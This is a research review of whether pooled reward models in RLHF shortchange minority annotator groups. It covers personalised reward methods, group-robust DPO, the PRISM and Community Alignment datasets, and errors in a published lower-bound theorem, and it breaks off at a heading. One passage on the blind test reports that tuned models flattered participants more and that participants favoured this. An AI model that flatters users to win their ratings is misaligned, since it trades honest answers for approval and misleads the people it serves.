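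Shared features helped the minority at shares of 10% and below, but separate reward models did better at 15% and 20%. This would make sense if a group with enough labels of its own gains little from the majority's labels, and its preferences are harder to represent with shared features. The paper attributes the reversal to separate reward models lowering the majority's scores. That explanation fits the results at 20%, where the majority scored 0.522 with separate reward models and 0.599 with shared features, but not at 15%, where the majority also did slightly better with separate reward models (0.538 against 0.530).

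The scores are too erratic to show where the crossover lies. With separate reward models, the minority scored 0.239 at a 1% share but only 0.137 at 5%. Five times as many labels shouldn't make a reward model worse, so chance differences between training runs are a more likely cause. The published error margins, between 0.002 and 0.004, are far too small to cover a drop of this size, and the reversals, at 0.040 and 0.026, are smaller than the drop.

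In a third experiment, on dialogue, the majority rather than the minority had the lower reward. The majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority share, shared features raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017, close to the 0.032 it had with the gold reward, while the majority's score fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Max-min tuning is supposed to protect the group with the lowest reward, so by that standard the shared features made things worse.

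None of these experiments fitted one reward model to everyone's labels. They show that having few labels hurts a minority even when it has its own reward model, but they can't show how much more a shared model would hurt it.

### The same labels, with and without the user

One can measure how much sharing a reward model hurts performance by training it on the same labels with and without the annotators' identities. Zhao and colleagues did this in both of their simulations. One has 100 users and draws on the Personal-LLM dataset, and the other has five writing styles and draws on the DSP dataset. Every user supplied 20 labels.

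| Reward model | Knows the user? | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | No | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | Yes | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Yes | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalized-RLHF | Yes | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
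| Personalized-RLHF, reweighted | Yes | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalized-RLHF, regularised | Yes | 71.3% | 90.1% | 69.1% | 79.0% |
| PAFO | Yes | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Only the plain Bradley-Terry model is a single reward model in the sense used here. All the others receive some information about the user. Personalized-RLHF learns a vector for each user and, in this implementation, also takes examples of the user's past choices as input. The reweighted and regularised models are versions of Personalized-RLHF.

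On DSP, Personalized-RLHF raised the minority's accuracy from 31.5% to 69.7% and left the majority's almost unchanged. A single reward model could not have done this, because users with different favourite styles disagree whenever they compare one favourite with the other. If it were right for the minority 70% of the time, it could be right for the majority only about 29% of the time. The number of minority labels was the same with and without personalization, so sharing a reward model, rather than scarce data, caused most of the minority's low accuracy.

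On Personal-LLM, the same change raised the minority's accuracy by 14 points. With 300 test pairs from the 15 minority users, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

Scarcity may account for some of what remained. Further training on minority labels alone brought Personalized-RLHF to 82.7% for the minority on DSP and 86.7% on Personal-LLM. The existing labels were enough to reach those scores, so a lack of labels can explain at most the last 17 and 13 points. This is close to a group-only control, but the model had already trained on everyone's labels and may have learned from the majority what makes a response good in general.

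Giving a reward model information about the user only helps if the model uses it, and two of the personalised models did no better overall than the plain one. Variational preference learning was less accurate for the minority in both simulations. Group Preference Optimization, which uses a transformer to learn representations of users, gained 2 points on DSP and lost 23 on Personal-LLM.

### Inferring what kind of user someone is

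Variational preference learning was an early attempt to do without group labels. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had an encoder read a few of a user's past choices and produce a distribution over a vector $z$, which stands for whatever shapes that user's preferences. The reward model then scores responses with the help of $z$. Training maximises

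$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_h)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $D_h$ is the set of choices by user $h$ and $q$ is the encoder's distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions. The second, with weight $\lambda$, keeps the distribution close to a fixed one, $p(z)$, that is the same for every user.

The method needs several labels from each person but no demographic information. Poddar and colleagues tested it in three simulated robotics environments and on two language datasets with users whose preferences conflict. They report that the language reward models outperformed existing methods by 10–25%.

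Later comparisons have been less favourable. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the encoder can stop distinguishing between users. It gives everyone nearly the same distribution, which brings the penalty close to zero, and the reward model learns to ignore $z$, so it is effectively a single reward model for all users. They attribute this to sparse and ambiguous labels, combined with a reward model that can predict choices fairly well from the text alone.

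They compared the methods on three datasets. In Pets, responses describe a dog, a cat, a rabbit or a bird, and two types of user disagree only about whether dogs are better than cats. The other two, UF-P-2 and UF-P-4, use real prompts and simulated users who each care about one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. There are two types of user in the first and four in the second. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta:

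| Dataset | Plain Bradley-Terry | Variational preference learning | Swap-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| UF-P-2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| UF-P-4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

Variational preference learning works almost perfectly on Pets, but on the more realistic datasets it does no better than ignoring the user. On UF-P-4, the user vector carried no information at any of the three values of λ tested, with either the 3-billion-parameter model or a larger one. On UF-P-2, one setting kept 88% of the vector's dimensions active but gained only 0.1 points, so a vector can vary between users without improving predictions.

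The result on Pets may also overstate the method's benefit, because the plain model's score there is suspiciously low. If all six pairings of the four animals were equally common, the two types would disagree only on dog versus cat, one pair in six, and a single reward model could reach 92%. Either most of the test pairs compared a dog with a cat, or the plain model was poorly fitted.

Kim and Kim noticed that if one swaps the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's labels, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes, the average of $z$ changes sign in a working encoder. In a collapsed encoder it stays the same. Their swap-guided method trains the encoder to change the sign, which raised accuracy on UF-P-4 by 4.5 points. The swap can also check, with little compute, whether a reward model is actually personalised. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a check, but a collapsed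 encoder would explain why variational preference learning did about as well as the plain model for both groups on DSP.

### Giving minority labels more weight

If a reward model is less accurate for a minority because the minority has fewer labels in the loss, a simple remedy is to give each of those labels more weight. In the results of Zhao and colleagues, the reweighted model's accuracy for the minority is about 73% in both simulations, well above the plain model's, but most of that improvement comes from also giving the model information about the user. Compared with Personalized-RLHF alone, reweighting added only 3 points for the minority in each simulation, which on Personal-LLM means nine more correct predictions out of 300. It lowered the majority's accuracy only on DSP.

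The reweighting was also mild. Minority labels counted 1.1, 1.2 or 1.3 times as much as the others, but a 15% minority would need a weight of 5.7 to have as much total influence as the majority. Zhao and colleagues reported the weight that was best for the majority among those that reduced unfairness. A larger weight might have helped the minority more and hurt the majority more.

This comparison doesn't include a reweighted plain model, so it doesn't show what reweighting can do for a single reward model. On DSP, weights up to 1.3 would probably do very little. A well-fitted single reward model ranks the styles by popularity, so minority labels would need more than five times the normal weight before any rare style overtook the business style. Beyond that point, every gain for the minority would be a loss for the business or academic users.

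Zhao and colleagues' method, PAFO, tries to avoid this tradeoff by using group labels only during training. It first trains a personalised model on everyone's labels, then a specialist model on the minority's. A final model learns to reproduce the specialist's reward margins on minority pairs and the first model's margins on the rest. In both simulations, this raised the minority's accuracy by almost 5 points over Personalized-RLHF and slightly improved the majority's. When the researchers used the first model's margins for all pairs, most of the minority's gain disappeared. The paper's headline gains of 18 and 43 points are relative to the plain model, so they too come mostly from personalisation.

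### Training on the worst group's loss

Fixed weights correct for a group's size, but a group can also fare badly because its preferences are hard to learn. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, therefore let the weights depend on each group's loss. Their method looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; L_g(\pi)$$

where $L_g$ is the DPO loss averaged over group $g$'s labels. At each step, the algorithm raises the weight of a group in proportion to the exponential of its loss and then updates the policy with the new weights. The prompt also names the group, so the policy can respond differently to different groups. It is not a test of a single reward for everyone, even though a single model serves them all.

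The simulated experiments nearly separate the effect of group size from that of difficulty. Two groups supplied 300 preferences in total, and Ramesh and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. In the first scenario, the groups supplied 20% and 80% of the data but made similar comparisons. In the second, the groups were the same size, but one group's comparisons were harder to learn from. The third had both differences. The baselines were ordinary training and training that weights each label inversely to the size of its group.

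The most relevant version of the simulation gave the groups different tastes and one set of features. When the only other difference was group size, robust DPO did slightly better than weighting by size, and robust IPO, a related method with a squared loss, exactly matched weighting by size. When the only other difference was difficulty, weighting by size had no effect because the groups were already equal in size. Robust training then lowered the worst group's loss, but robust IPO overfitted and chose worse responses for the worst-off group than ordinary IPO did.

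The paper's main version of the simulation is less informative about conflict because it swaps both the features and their weights between the groups. Under the published formulas, the two groups then assign the same reward to any given response, so a policy that ignored the group could have been optimal for both. The groups conflict only because the fitted policy applies one set of weights to two sets of features.

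Ramesh and colleagues also tuned Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The model learned to prefer each country's most popular answer to another answer chosen at random. Over five runs, robust training improved the loss and accuracy of the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. The two worst-served groups were numbered second and fifth. If the numbers follow the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, which had the most data, with 712. China had the least, with 309, and was among the better-served groups. The two worst-served groups were already behind before preference training, so the starting model explains their position better than scarcity does.

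Neither *SharedRep-RLHF* nor Zhao and colleagues included this method in their comparisons. It is still unclear how much of the method's benefit a single reward model could get without knowing the user's group.

### Controls for a convincing experiment

An experiment to separate the effect of a shared reward from the effect of scarce data would first keep the minority's data the same in every condition. The researcher might pool the same 500 minority labels with 500, 2,000 or 5,000 majority labels, so that the minority's share fell from 50% to about 9%.

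| Condition | Minority labels | Majority labels | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | None needed | None needed | The best that tuning can achieve |
| Group-only reward model | 500 | 0 | Gold reward, for the cost of having few labels |
| Pooled reward model | 500 | 500, 2,000 or 5,000 | Group-only model, for the net effect of sharing |
| Reweighted pooled model | 500 | 500, 2,000 or 5,000 | Pooled model, for the effect of the minority's share |

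The group-only reward model is the most important of these controls. If it performs as badly for the minority as the pooled model does, sharing is not the main problem. It should start from the same language model as the pooled one and be trained without the majority's labels, unlike the specialist that Zhao and colleagues trained. The comparison measures only the net effect of sharing, because majority labels can also help the minority, as they did in *SharedRep-RLHF* when the model learned about brevity from both groups. Repeating the group-only condition with 1,000 and 2,000 minority labels would show whether scarce data was still limiting the model.

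In the reweighted model, the minority's labels should have the same total weight as the majority's. This removes the majority's advantage in numbers, but the groups still disagree, and the model gets no new information about the minority. If reweighting closes most of the gap to the group-only model, the gap was mainly due to the majority having more labels. If the gap remains, no choice of weights is likely to be enough, and the groups need different rewards.

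The gold-reward reference shows how much of the loss comes from tuning itself. It should include one policy tuned for the minority alone and one tuned for an equal compromise between the groups. The difference between them is the conflict part of a group's loss in the four-part split. *SharedRep-RLHF* used only a compromise policy, so its gold scores can't show how much the minority lost by sharing a policy.

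Every condition also needs several training runs. In the GSM8K experiment, the minority's score moved by about 0.1 in the wrong direction between neighbouring shares, more than the whole effect of scarcity in the film-review experiment.

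## What preference data from real people shows

Experimenters design constructed groups to disagree. Most public datasets of real people's preferences don't record who made each choice, but PRISM and Community Alignment do. On both, fitting rewards to individual annotators has brought little or no benefit. Yet the tuned model often changes when researchers change which people supply the labels.

### Two datasets that identify their annotators

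*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links feedback from 1,500 participants to a survey of their backgrounds and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. The participants held 8,011 conversations with language models and rated 68,371 responses. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each later message. The British and American samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the whole pool leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

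*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) turned the PRISM ratings into 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters, or about 41 each. Because people wrote their own prompts, they hardly ever judged the same pair. PRISM therefore can't directly show how often two groups disagree, and nobody can calculate an agreement ceiling for it. If a reward model predicts older people's choices less well than younger people's, the two groups may want different answers or may have asked about different things.

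*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. An annotator picks the best of four responses, so each choice gives three preference pairs. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses, so groups can be compared on the same material. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses the English subset, in which about 770 people made roughly 60 choices each.

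The 15,000 people sometimes associated with Community Alignment took part in a separate survey for the same paper. Each saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose between four answers to each one. Two answers were written to lean towards opposite ends of a scale of values, such as religious and traditional against secular, a third was written to be balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. In every country, people's average scores centred on "balanced" but spread widely in both directions.

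Some of that spread is chance, because each person saw about seven prompts on each of the two main value scales. If people picked at random among the three value-laden answers, their average scores would still have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The survey shows that people choose differently when the answers offer a real choice of values, but the spread overstates how firmly they hold those values.

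Ordinary preference data often doesn't include that choice. When Zhang and colleagues drew four answers to the same prompt from one model, at least one answer expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. They then tried to teach a model particular values using PRISM's responses, but all four tuning methods worked poorly. The methods worked much better when a model had written the four answers together after being told to represent diverse values. Writing the answers this way raised the coverage of traditional values to 60%, and Community Alignment used the same approach. A lack of visible conflict in PRISM may therefore mean only that its answers were too similar to provoke any.

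### Searching for individual preferences

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether knowing who an annotator is helps to predict that person's choices. Their reward for user $u$ is

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

As in *SharedRep-RLHF*, the reward is a weighted sum of a few shared features, which $V$ here extracts from the 4,096 numbers in $e(x,y)$. But here each user's weights are the sum of $\bar{w}$, which is the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$, which is user $u$'s departure from it. Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a single reward model, so comparing accuracy with and without these terms shows how much personalisation helps.

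Personalisation gave no benefit on Community Alignment in a test of 200 annotators with a median of 225 pairs each. The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of their held-out choices, and fitting it to their labels raised this to about 67%. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. Personalisation also didn't help annotators with at least 250 pairs, or 60 newcomers whose weights the researchers fitted to between 5 and 50 of their own pairs. On PRISM, the shared reward raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, and a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another person's weights did.

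To check that the method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues planted some in PRISM. They split users into two groups with opposite tastes and altered the numbers representing each pair of responses to match. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the planted signal to 83% with it, while a single reward direction for everyone reached only 57%. Forty-odd labels per person are therefore enough to detect two strongly opposed groups.

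The planted preference was very strong, though. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the difference between two responses typically extends about 1/64 of its length along a random direction. The weaker of the two planted signals in the published results was half the median length of these differences, about 32 times as large. Planting it also added a difference between the responses that the originals may have lacked. The test makes it unlikely that PRISM's annotators fall into sharply opposed camps whose disagreement shows up clearly in these responses, but the researchers acknowledge that it could easily miss milder differences.

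Eldagla and colleagues also found that an earlier, more encouraging result came from a formatting error. The public code for LoRe, another method of fitting personal rewards, stored chosen responses as plain text but rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen response from its punctuation. Correcting the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from.

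### A blind test with returning participants

Predicting old choices is only an indirect test of whether people would like the tuned model. Kirk and colleagues therefore invited PRISM's participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each held conversations on four topics with four unlabelled models. All but some of the prompted versions used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters from Meta:

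- the generic model as released;
- the same model tuned with DPO on the pooled PRISM labels;
- a version tuned on the same labels that also learned a short code for each participant;
- a prompted model that received a description of the participant but no further training.

| Model | Chosen after the first answer | Odds of being chosen, relative to generic | Rating after the conversation, relative to generic (0–100 scale) |
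|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 |
| Pooled tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Pooled tuning clearly beat the generic model, while personal tuning added little. Based on the odds, someone choosing between only two models would pick the pooled one over the generic one about 57% of the time, and the personal one over the pooled one about 53% of the time. Personal tuning's small lead was statistically significant in ratings, at 1.5 points out of 100, but it just missed significance in first choices and was not significant in final rankings.

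Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on people who want contradictory things did not reduce the benefit for individuals. This is harder to judge because the tuned models' first answers were longer, averaging 355 characters against the generic model's 306. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of an answer being chosen by 1.57, so 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, which is most of the pooled model's 31% advantage. Adjusting for length weakened the pooled model's lead more than the personal model's. The tuned models also flattered participants more and acted more like a friend, and participants favored both traits. People whose values conflict may still share a liking for long, flattering answers.

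The pooled model could also adapt to people without data identifying them. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so their prompts may have indicated whose preferences applied, a possibility Kirk and colleagues raise. The experiments with constructed groups gave opposed groups the same kinds of prompt, which made this adaptation harder.

These results average over all participants, so they show that pooled tuning helped the typical volunteer but not whether it helped every group. The average gain was 4.3 points, but a group of 50 people could still have gained nothing or even lost several points. With four conversations per person, such a group would supply about 200 ratings of each model, enough to detect a large loss but not a small one.

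Kirk and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to play each participant. When shown a participant's four conversations, the simulated user picked the same favourite 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, so even a perfect personal reward model would often mispredict their answers. When simulated users held their own conversations, these were much more alike than those of real people. Language models used as annotators are thus a poor guide to how much individuals differ.

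### Changing who supplies the labels

Ratings can differ between groups even when individual raters are hard to tell apart. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's responses to prompts related to gender. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, and about three people rated each response. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, conservatives rated responses 27% higher than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did.

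These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale, so they most naturally describe the odds of a higher rating. If half of women's toxicity ratings were above some point on the scale, about 45% of men's would be. The groups' ratings overlapped heavily, and people within each group also disagreed. Agreement on toxicity within the six groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

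The researchers then tuned models on one group's ratings at a time. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models tuned on conservatives' ratings. The difference between models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings was 4.7 points. On toxicity, models tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those tuned on men's. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups, so scarce data can't explain these differences.

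But these results may reflect how strictly people rate rather than which responses they prefer. In all three comparisons, the better-scoring model was tuned on ratings from the group that had judged the original responses more harshly. A constant difference in strictness would not affect a reward model fitted to comparisons between responses, but Ali and colleagues trained on the ratings themselves, so it could affect their result. They also measured the models on the same scales, which doesn't show whether conservatives would prefer the model tuned on conservatives' ratings.

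Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority's verdict for each response. This fits the concern that majority votes discard useful information, but keeping every rating also provided about three times as many training examples, which may explain some of the difference.

Sana and colleagues changed the mix of raters instead of isolating single groups. They used sortition, the lottery method used to select citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 PRISM raters whose age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status roughly matched those of American adults. They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this panel's labels and compared it with a model tuned on all 1,394 raters' labels. They also tuned a third model on everyone's labels, weighting each rater by their chance of being selected for the panel.

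As an outside standard, the researchers used 75 principles for chatbots that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The full-pool model lost to the panel model 61.8% of the time, but to the reweighted model only 52.0% of the time.

The difference between 61.8% and 52.0% is a reason to doubt that representativeness explains the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted loss equals the panel's loss averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if demographic balance were the main cause, reweighting should have helped by a similar amount. Another possible explanation is the panel's smaller dataset. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the panel model trained on each of its labels far more often. The Borda score below is the average number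 of other models' answers, out of four, that GPT-5.2 ranked below the model's own.

| Labels used for tuning | Raters | Pairs | Approximate passes through the data | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
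| None (untuned model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

The models that made more passes over their training data scored higher. Sana and colleagues checked whether the panel model had simply changed more during training by stopping it early, and the models' ranking stayed the same. But the panel model had still made about 12 passes by then. A random panel of 145 raters would have been a better control, because it would have had equally little data without the demographic balance. The researchers also drew only one panel, so its success may depend on the particular people in it. The 2-point gain from reweighting is more convincing evidence that it matters who labels the data, but the gain is small, and it includes the effect of weighting raters equally however many pairs they supplied.

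A reward model can also be trained for a single country on labels from that country. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) did this with PRISM labels from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. It started from two existing reward models, a small one from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and tested the resulting models on people from the same country whose labels were not used in training.

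| Starting reward model | Training | Mexico | South Africa | Average of seven countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | As released | 51.6% | 64.1% | 58.6% |
| OpenAssistant | Country's labels | 60.9% | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Tülu 3 | As released | 51.6% | 63.4% | 62.6% |
| Tülu 3 | Country's labels | 52.2% | 61.5% | 62.9% |

A country's own labels raised the small model's accuracy by 3.6 points on average but barely changed the larger model's. In South Africa they lowered the accuracy of both. The scores for Mexico are consistent with a test set of 122 pairs, which would give a standard error of about 4.5 points. PRISM raters average 41 pairs each, so those pairs would come from about three people.

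The comparison also lacks a reward model tuned on PRISM labels from all countries. The small model may have improved because it learned what PRISM's raters have in common, such as how they judge very short answers. Eldagla and colleagues gained a similar 4.3 points on PRISM with a reward that was the same for everyone. Another test by Oh and colleagues suggests that most preferences are shared. When they trained only on pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the released model, average accuracy fell to 46.9% for the small model and 39.1% for Tülu 3.

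The study by Verhoeven and colleagues is closest to the constructed-group experiments, because it tests how well pooled reward models predict the choices of different kinds of people. They trained one type of reward model 25 times on different subsets of users and tested it on the users left out. On Community Alignment, the model did substantially worse for annotators with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of these annotators were recruited in a second round meant to bring in less-educated people, so something else about that round may be responsible. They found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed. On PRISM, the annotator's background mattered much less than which language model had written the response.

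Other studies audit finished reward models. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven reward models' scores for answers to opinion questions with the answers that demographic groups gave. The overall match depended mainly on the reward model, although the models tended to match the same groups best. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) had eight reward models score abstracts from eight academic disciplines and counted unequal average scores as unfair. But tuning compares responses to the same prompt, so a higher average for physics than for economics does not necessarily change what the tuned model writes. Neither audit compares a reward model trained on pooled labels with one trained on a single group's labels, so they can show whose opinions a finished reward model resembles but not whether pooling caused the resemblance.

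### What the averages can hide

The null results for individuals and the differences between groups are compatible. Suppose 55% of one group's labels favour formal answers, compared with 50% of everyone else's. With 41 pairs, one person's rate has a standard error of about 8 points, so a 5-point difference is undetectable in any individual. With 300 people, the standard error of the group's rate is below 1 point, even if members vary considerably. Eldagla and colleagues fitted a separate term for each person, but a term shared by everyone in a group would have had a much better chance of detecting a difference like this.

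But such a difference might not matter much for a single reward model, because knowing the group improves accuracy only where the groups' majorities prefer different responses. The null results therefore suggest that annotators in these datasets seldom want opposite things in a way that the reward model's features can represent, but they are weaker evidence about whether annotators differ in general.

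Demographic categories may also be a poor way to identify conflicting preferences. People of the same age, gender or nationality often disagree, as the low agreement within groups in the study by Ali and colleagues shows. In the blind test, participants gave an average rating of 52 to models that received only their demographic details in their prompts, 59 to models that also received a summary of their past preferences, and 65 to personally tuned models. The prompted models gave shorter answers, which probably lowered their ratings, but knowing people's demographics was not enough to satisfy them. People who dislike being told to see a doctor, for example, might form a real preference group that a survey of age and income would not identify.

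All of this evidence also depends on who takes part. PRISM recruited its participants through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and they used English even if they normally speak Spanish or Hebrew. Only about a third returned for the blind test, and they may like chatbots more than those who didn't return. People who rarely join online studies are missing from both the training labels and the tests, so these experiments could leave out the groups that pooled training serves worst.

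Preference labels can also make disagreement look more serious than it is, because they don't show whether the rejected response was good enough. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysian participants marked responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. At least two of the three accepted more than one response on 79% of the 107 prompts. *Hidden Consensus* interprets this as a sign of several valid cultural viewpoints, but participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent judgements at that rate would give a figure of about 80% by chance. The more modest conclusion is that people often find several answers acceptable, so a group that doesn't get its favourite may lose little.

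A pooled reward model may do much worse than a personal one on a few contested topics, but this would barely change average accuracy. Suppose a minority of 15% wants the opposite of everyone else on 5% of pairs, and its members follow that preference 70% of the time. A pooled model that sides with the majority would predict only 30% of the minority's choices on those pairs, while a personal one could predict 70%. Over the whole dataset, the improvement would be $0.15 \times 0.05 \times 0.40$, or 0.3 percentage points. An imperfect personal model would gain less, which would be hard to distinguish from the variation of about 0.2 points between runs that Eldagla and colleagues report. The blind test offers some evidence against such a loss, since one of its four topics was a controversy in the participant's own community, and the advantage of tuning was no smaller there. But participants chose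 the controversy themselves, and many people would have to discuss the same one to show whether a model tuned on everyone's labels sides with the majority.

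## The lower bound on the alignment gap, checked against the experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues present a theorem, which they call an impossibility result, that puts a lower bound on a group's alignment gap. Such a theorem could show how much a group must lose under a single reward model, which experiments on particular annotators can't. The bound correctly rises as the group's share of the labels shrinks and as its preferences become more unusual. But the proof contains several errors, and in the 80/20 example the bound is about a thousand times smaller than the minority's actual loss.

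### The lemma and the theorem

The theory assumes a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the text:

$$r_\phi(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that describes a prompt and a response, and $\phi$ is the list of weights that training has to find. Pooled training finds the weights $\phi^*$, while training on group $u$'s labels alone would find $\phi_u^*$. Lemma 1 gives a minimum distance between them:

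$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

$D$ is an upper limit on the length of any feature vector, and $\eta(u)$ is the group's share of the labels. The quantity $\epsilon$ measures how far the group stands apart from the rest. Let $u$ and $j$ be the two groups whose preferences differ most. Then

$$\epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u, p_j) - \max_{k \neq u} \mathrm{TV}(p_k, p_j)$$

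where TV is the total variation distance. So $\epsilon$ is how much farther $u$ is from $j$ than any other group is. With only two groups, it is simply the distance between them.

Theorem 1 turns the distance between weights into a loss:

$$F_u(\pi_u^*) - F_u(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{64\,L_\pi\,\beta^2 D^2}$$

The left side is the alignment gap for group $u$ under the pooled policy $\pi$, and $\beta$ is the KL weight. The theorem requires every policy to give every response a probability of at least $c$, and $L_\pi$ is $1/c$. The constant $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\Psi^\top\Psi$, where the matrix $\Psi$ stacks the feature vectors of all the responses. This eigenvalue is zero if some change in the weights would leave every reward the same.

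Chakraborty and colleagues call $u$ the minority, but they identify it by its distance from the other groups, so it could supply most of the labels. The definition also depends on how the experimenter divides the annotators into groups. Suppose the 20% minority in the 80/20 example were recorded as two groups of 10% with identical preferences. The two groups would be equally far from the majority, so $\epsilon$ would be zero and the bound would disappear, even though the labels, the reward model and the policy would be unchanged.

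### The steps of the proof

The first step of the proof is that, with unlimited labels, the pooled reward model reproduces the groups' average preference, $p^* = \sum_k \eta(k)\,p_k$. The supporting argument wrongly places the minimum of the loss where the model's KL divergence from every group is zero, which is possible only if all the groups agree. The result still holds, because the only part of the loss that training can change is the model's divergence from this average. In the 80/20 example, pooling adds at least 0.25 to the loss per label compared with separate reward models.

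Next comes the distance between group $u$ and the mixture. By the triangle inequality, the distance from $u$ to $j$ is no more than the distance from $u$ to the mixture plus the distance from the mixture to $j$. The latter is at most the average of all the groups' distances to $j$, weighted by their shares. Rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_u, p^*) \;\ge\; (1-\eta(u))\,\epsilon$$

For the minority in the 80/20 example, the right side of the bound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This equals the actual gap, because response A is preferred in 74% of the pooled labels and 10% of the minority's labels, a difference of 0.64.

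To get from preferences to rewards, the proof shows that changing the weights by some distance changes a Bradley-Terry probability by at most $4D$ times that distance. Two probabilities that differ by 0.64 must therefore come from weights at least $0.64/(4D)$ apart, which is Lemma 1.

The remaining steps go from rewards to the gap. The KL penalty makes the tuning objective strongly concave, so a policy's loss grows at least quadratically with its distance from the group's best policy. The probability floor converts that distance into a difference in log-probabilities. In the exact solution of the tuning objective, each response's log-probability contains the reward term $r(x,y)/\beta$ minus a normalising term, $\log Z(x)$.

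Finally, $\lambda_\psi$ converts the difference in rewards into a difference in weights, and Lemma 1 supplies the minimum for that.

The proof of the lemma that Chakraborty and colleagues published in the ICML proceedings in July 2024 contained an error. It set the distance from $u$ to the mixture equal to the average distance from $u$ to each group, but that average is only an upper limit, because groups on either side of $u$ can cancel out. Suppose three groups of equal size prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The mixture is 0.5, so a pooled reward model is perfect for the middle group, but the old lemma implies a positive reward error for that group. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledged the error in a December 2024 revision, which uses the triangle inequality instead. The published theorem also multiplied by $L_\pi$ where its proof divided by it, so the bound as stated grew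 without limit as the probability floor fell.

### What the theorem assumes

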